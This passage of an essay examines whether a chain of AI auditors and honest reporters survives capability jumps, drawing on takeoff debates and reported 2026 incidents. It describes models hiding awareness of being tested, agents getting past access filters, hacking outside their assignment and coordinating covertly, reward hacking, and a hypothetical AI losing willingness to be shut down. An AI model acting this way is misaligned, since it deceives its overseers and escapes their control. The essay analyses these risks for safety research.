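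- The draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it manages other AI agents. Internal reports suggested that it could pass on their claims to users without verifying them.
- The draft understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them.

Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and revised the draft. The missing material on managing other agents also showed that the automated audit had only limited coverage of such situations.

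This was a useful check on the report, but a weak test of the chain. Mythos 5 wasn't clearly the weaker model. Anthropic rates the two as comparable at AI research, and Mythos 5 as better at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 was also comparing the draft with what people at Anthropic had already noticed, so it could find a known problem that the draft left out, but would have had little chance of finding one that nobody had discovered.

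An auditor that sees only behaviour can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. When Anthropic examined Opus 5's internals, it found cases where the model was aware of being graded but didn't mention it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* recounts that when Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse. The ordinary audit probably made Opus 4.6 look slightly safer than it was.

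None of this gives a miss rate for the formula, because nobody has a complete list of any Claude model's faults to compare with what the auditors found. Auditors from another company might miss different faults. In 2025, Anthropic ran its auditing agent on OpenAI's models as well as its own, and saw concerning behaviour from every model in simulated tests. An outside auditor removes the direct inheritance from one checkpoint to the next, but results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that it would still share some of the new model's mistakes.

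## What happens when capability jumps

Whichever auditor developers choose, the plan assumes *continuous progress*: each new model is only a little more capable than the last one that passed. Three situations would upset it:

- Developers train a much stronger model and have nothing in between to check.
- A model gains ability with the same weights, because it gets better tools, more time to reason or better *scaffolding* (the software that feeds it information, carries out its actions and connects its copies).
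- Ability grows smoothly, but one small gain takes the model past the point where it can defeat its auditors.

Each of these breaks the loop at a different step.

### A large gain with no model in between

A large capability gain breaks the loop at step 2, which requires a small increment, and weakens the later steps too. In the earlier example, a gain worth 25 ordinary steps needs an honest update of 12,500 bits, more than the 10,000 needed to switch to a human simulator. If switching takes only 2,000 bits, a gain worth five steps is enough to make the honest update larger than the switch. The audit also gets weaker, because the old predictor may no longer follow the new one's plans.

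Under step 6, developers go back and try a smaller increment. That works if they trained for too long between checks. It may not work if the gain came from a new kind of network, because there may be no way to develop the new network gradually from the old weights.

They could instead train a weak version of the new design, about as capable as the last trusted model. But it would share no weights with that model, and separately trained models can encode the same facts differently. It seems safer to treat the weak version as the first predictor of a new chain and start again from step 1, though they would have to do this every time the design changes. The old trusted pair could still help, since it can examine a plan without sharing any weights with the model that produced it.

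### More ability from the same weights

Each new checkpoint starts a new round of the loop. If capability rises without a new checkpoint, nothing prompts developers to start the round at step 2, so they also skip the tests and the audit.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) states that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Developers who had checked a reporter only with the first harness would have checked a much less capable system than the one they could already run.

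An honest reporter may still work here, because the weights are the same and a given pattern of activations should still mean much the same thing. But the knowledge may now be spread across several agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Suppose agents in the SmartVault shared information this way. One learns how to replay old camera footage and another learns how to open the door, but neither has yet read the other's message. A reporter attached to either agent could honestly answer that the diamond is safe, because that agent knows only half the plan.

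Developers can fix this by treating the weights, tools, scaffolding and reasoning time as one system, and repeating steps 4 and 5 whenever any of them changes. Gains from tools or scaffolding are easier to handle than a large gain from training, because developers can give the auditor the same scaffolding and can remove the new tool if the system fails.

It's harder to test what other people will build after a release. Lower prices also help attackers afford more attempts. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. At a third of the cost, the same budget pays for three times as many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent with 100 attempts and 95 percent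 with 300.

Models may not yet gain much from practice alone. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark in July that uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and the models struggled. This result is mildly reassuring, since developers are more likely to notice a new tool than a model that gradually teaches itself. But it predates GPT-6 Astra.

### Crossing a threshold

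With a threshold, steps 2 to 4 can go exactly as planned. The audit in step 5 fails, and the developers get a pass.

In a debate with Christiano about how quickly AI will advance, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that before an AI can hide its actions completely, perhaps only two hours before, another will be able to hide 95 percent of their meaning (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that the earlier AI won't try anything because it doesn't want to get caught.

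A simple calculation shows how abrupt this could be. Suppose a successful hidden act is worth 1 to the model, getting caught costs it 99, and *c* is its chance of staying hidden. Acting is worthwhile on average if

*c* − 99(1 − *c*) > 0,

which means that *c* has to be above 99 percent.

| Chance of staying hidden | Average value of acting | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −4 | Nothing |
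| 98% | −1 | Nothing |
| 99.5% | +0.5 | Acts, and developers catch one attempt in 200 |
| 100% | +1 | Acts, and developers catch nothing |

Behavioural tests would give the same clean result at 95 and 98 percent, and probably at 99.5 percent too. Yudkowsky adds that when a model first starts to avoid things its operators would object to, the operators will probably mistake this for good behaviour.

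This is a good argument for having a reporter. A model that holds back because it expects to be caught has to represent that expectation somewhere, and an honest reporter could reveal it well before the model reaches 99 percent. But developers would have to ask about it while the reporter still worked.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that even optimists usually expect monitoring to break down once people who have only untrusted advice to rely on can't recognise malicious behaviour when it is pointed out to them. He says nobody knows when that will happen. At that point, *R*<sub>k</sub> could correctly warn about the transistor attack and still be of little use, because the developers couldn't tell the warning from a false alarm.

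### The argument over takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2018, Christiano argued for a continuous takeoff, predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have nearly as much impact. The world would therefore have changed a great deal before the most powerful systems arrived.

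Human evolution seems to count against this view, because chimpanzees have brains much like ours but nothing like our technology. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, and a quality that nobody is trying to improve can jump. AI developers try to improve usefulness directly, so it should rise more steadily. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the general pattern.

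Yudkowsky accepts that every breakthrough has precursors but denies that the precursors must have much effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not slightly slower aeroplanes, and no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas was handling 10 percent of its transactions a year earlier. He thinks humans show that a small change to a brain can produce ability across a huge range of new subjects, whatever evolution was selecting for. He doesn't expect to see a warning in economic output either, because regulation and slow adoption would keep it close to its trend until the end.

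He also thinks that self-improvement could have a threshold like that of a nuclear reactor. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to about one 22,000th of its starting value if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, and grows about 22,000-fold if each produces 1.001. The difference between the two factors is tiny, and a reactor could go from the first to the second in an hour. Somebody who knew the formula and could measure the factor would see the threshold coming, but nobody has a comparable formula for AI.

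In reply, Christiano said that models become more useful fairly smoothly as developers scale them up, and that the first version of an ability usually appears somewhat before it would be a very big deal. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so its impact would then take around a year to double, not weeks. He also thought Yudkowsky overestimated how far AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, broke from the trend. He said big improvements are easier where people have spent little money, and he expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time of takeoff.

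#### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more concerned with what happens to a model's alignment. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI begins to work very well in areas far beyond its training but its alignment doesn't carry over. The AI wouldn't have to rewrite itself for this to happen, since humans outperformed every other animal without understanding or controlling their own brains.

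Soares imagines a developer called OpenMind that successfully trains an AI to pursue goals described in English, accept being shut down and give good answers to moral questions. Then the AI's abilities start to generalise. It still reasons accurately, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about reasoning. But its willingness to be shut down disappears, because being shut down would interfere with almost any goal and nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals people want. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, but humans who understood this still invented condoms.

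In a second 2022 post, about why he thinks most research plans miss the hard part of alignment, Soares considers a reporter trained alongside a growing AI. He has two main objections:

- The AI's new abilities may not come from gradient descent. Most human technological knowledge built up in culture and not in genes, so a method that corrects the AI through training might have little hold on what it has learned.
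- The AI's concepts may quickly become unreadable. He compares the reporter to a brain scanner developed on mammals throughout their evolution. It might decode vision very well and still be useless once one species invents language and starts to think about topology.

Soares says that if the reporter does keep up, it is probably a very capable system itself. Developers then have to keep it honest through the same jump in capability, which is the problem they wanted it to solve.

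The first objection involves a capability gain without new weights, and the second resembles ARC's new prediction mode. Soares was arguing with an imagined version of another researcher and warned that he might have misrepresented the proposal. In the chain, developers can stop when an update is unusually large or a test fails, which gives some protection that his version lacks. But that helps only if the turn takes longer than the gap between checks. Soares doesn't measure how long it would take, and evolution is a single example.

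His view is also hard to test in advance. He said he wouldn't count good behaviour from today's models as evidence against it, and admitted that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. He could change his mind if he gained a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, although he couldn't specify the thresholds exactly.

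#### Later replies

The later review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to how much each side expects people to supervise the AI, and ends up mostly pessimistic. Supervision also matters for the chain, because developers can check gains they produce one training run at a time, but an AI that learns on its own for weeks has no natural stopping points for these checks.

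Other replies accept that progress is continuous but deny that this is reassuring. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the side of Mount Everest, a continuous slope that nobody would want to ski down. It discusses a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

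*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* similarly argues that AI output can grow at a steady rate while most of the visible change comes late. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. Three years before AI matches total human output, it adds less than 4 percent to the economy. One year before, it adds 33 percent. The economy then grows by half in one year and doubles in the next.

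If Christiano is right that AI's economic usefulness will grow continuously, there are more likely to be intermediate models to check. But the chain also requires that the translator need only a small update between those models and that the auditor's chance of being fooled change slowly, and neither follows from continuous growth in usefulness.

#### Christiano's remark in 2026

In August 2026, Christiano wrote that nothing "conceptually surprising" needs to change for a model that tries to hack Hugging Face for reward to become one that would try to take over the US government. The later model would be smarter but show the same kind of behaviour.

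This partly helps the chain. If the later model works in much the same way, the reporter may have no new prediction mode to translate. A reporter that can already recognise a model breaking its rules to get a reward may need little updating. Developers would also have real incidents to test it on, which are better evidence than staged thefts.

But it makes a hidden threshold more likely. If the model merely gets better at the same thing, without anything new appearing inside it, developers don't get the warning that an unusually large update would give, and the first clear difference could be a successful attempt. This effect seems more important, because the loop includes a response to a large update but none to an audit that wrongly passes. Christiano also meant the remark as a warning, as part of explaining why he doesn't expect the failure of existing methods to show people how to repair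 them. He claimed only that no new idea is *needed*, which doesn't rule one out.

### The record to late 2026

The broadest measure of AI progress looks continuous. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the rate of improvement had increased by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when developers began to focus on reinforcement learning and models that reason step by step.

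Progress that fits a straight line can still include large steps. The best score on the index rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 142.7 that December, about five months of average progress in three months. Because it also averages many abilities, a jump in one of them may not be visible in the index, as with average loss. On ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 30 percent in July and, with the standard harness, 62.7 percent in September.

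Hacking ability matters more to the chain, because it affects whether a model can tamper with its auditors. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in May that results on its cyber tasks were above the earlier trend. In September it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out a complete simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This was only one test, but the rate rose more than fourfold, a change that a general index would barely reflect.

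METR defines a model's *time horizon* as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It also said that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons, so a jump beyond 16 hours would not show up clearly.

#### Progress inside Anthropic

Public models may also make progress look slower than it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation with access to data on unreleased models. Its main result, as reported in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).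 METR knew of three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. As thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single step up at Mythos and no other change in pace.

The estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

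METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If METR is right, developers who check a reporter each time raw training compute doubles now face nearly twice as much new capability at each check, so a trigger that was safe could become unsafe even if no one changes it.

In 2021, Christiano predicted a stage at which AI would make people and AI together twice as good at further AI research. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Combined with the 1.9 figure, this implies that AI's help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to what Christiano described, although he meant the whole field and METR studied one company. Human researchers still control the work. So far the record fits his account of gradual change better than it fits a sudden leap, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who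 were mostly describing what happens later.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic disagreed, though the two had much of the same private data.

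### Stopping and going back

Developers who suspect a jump have four main options:

| Response | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | A dangerous threshold may be close | The current model still has to be safe to keep |
| Return to the last trusted model | The new reporter fails a check | The trusted model may have an undetected fault |
| Train models in between | The last increment was too large | A new design may have no useful halfway version |
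| Restrict tools and access | Ability has risen without new weights | Each new tool or use needs its own check |

OpenAI tried most of these in 2026. On 18 August, it announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the public version refused advanced cyber requests.

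A much broader pause followed in late September. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and all use of those models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government sites. Including tool use in the pause mattered because a pause in training alone would have left people free to make the same weights more capable with new scaffolding.

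On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. People outside OpenAI kept using older models, which is roughly the response to a failure recommended in step 6.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the model reached the "critical" risk level in cybersecurity and was the first public OpenAI model to be rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

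These events show that a leading developer can stop a run, hold back a finished model and accept the consequences. But in September OpenAI acted only after the model had got past its restrictions, whereas the chain relies on developers stopping beforehand, when a check fails. The pauses were also short compared with how long it might take to repair a reporter, and two weeks of better security won't solve the problem if the model has a new prediction mode that nobody can translate.

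Restarting after a long pause could cause a sudden takeoff, because computing power and new methods would have accumulated in the meantime. In the 2021 debate, Christiano said a sudden takeoff was very likely in a similar case, where people held off using AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then one day became willing. After a pause, developers would have to introduce the accumulated gains one at a time, with a check after each, instead of catching up in a single run.

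### Faster research and rivals who don't stop

Christiano's 2021 account of continuous progress already has the intervals getting shorter. AI makes the whole field twice as fast, then does so again after perhaps six months, and again after three. Suppose that each of these periods needs ten checks and that a check still takes three days:

| Length of period | Time between checks | Checking time as a share of the period |
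|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 18 days | 17% |
| 90 days | 9 days | 33% |
| 45 days | 4.5 days | 67% |
| 22.5 days | 2.25 days | 133% |

In the last row, the next model arrives before the developers have finished checking the current one. They then have to either slow the research to match the checks or speed up the checks.

AI could also help with checking by refitting the reporter, devising staged thefts and investigating disagreements much faster than people can. But this would make the chain more dependent on AI auditors and more vulnerable to mistakes they share, and people would have less time to notice that something had gone wrong. There is also no clear sign that research will slow down by itself. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next 12 months, although Globaia points out that its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

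Developers can slow down on their own only while they have a lead. A developer that is 90 days ahead can run 30 three-day checks before its rivals catch up. If everyone's research becomes twice as fast, the rivals catch up in 45 days, and the developer has time for only 15 checks.

An agreement to slow down would reduce this pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump rejected it. Anthropic's research was speeding up at the time.

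Such an agreement would be hard to verify for the same reason METR's findings are. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Outside inspectors with private access could check the size of each company's steps, but everyone else would have to trust them.

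Yudkowsky expected that if one group stopped because it couldn't align its AI, somebody else would go ahead anyway. Christiano is less fatalistic but thinks a delay would probably last months or years. He thinks the world probably couldn't hold back uncontrollable AI for four years, even with dramatic evidence of the danger.

A developer that stops at *M*<sub>k</sub> keeps a reporter it has reason to trust. But the vault may still face attacks planned by a rival's stronger model, and *M*<sub>k</sub> may not understand them.
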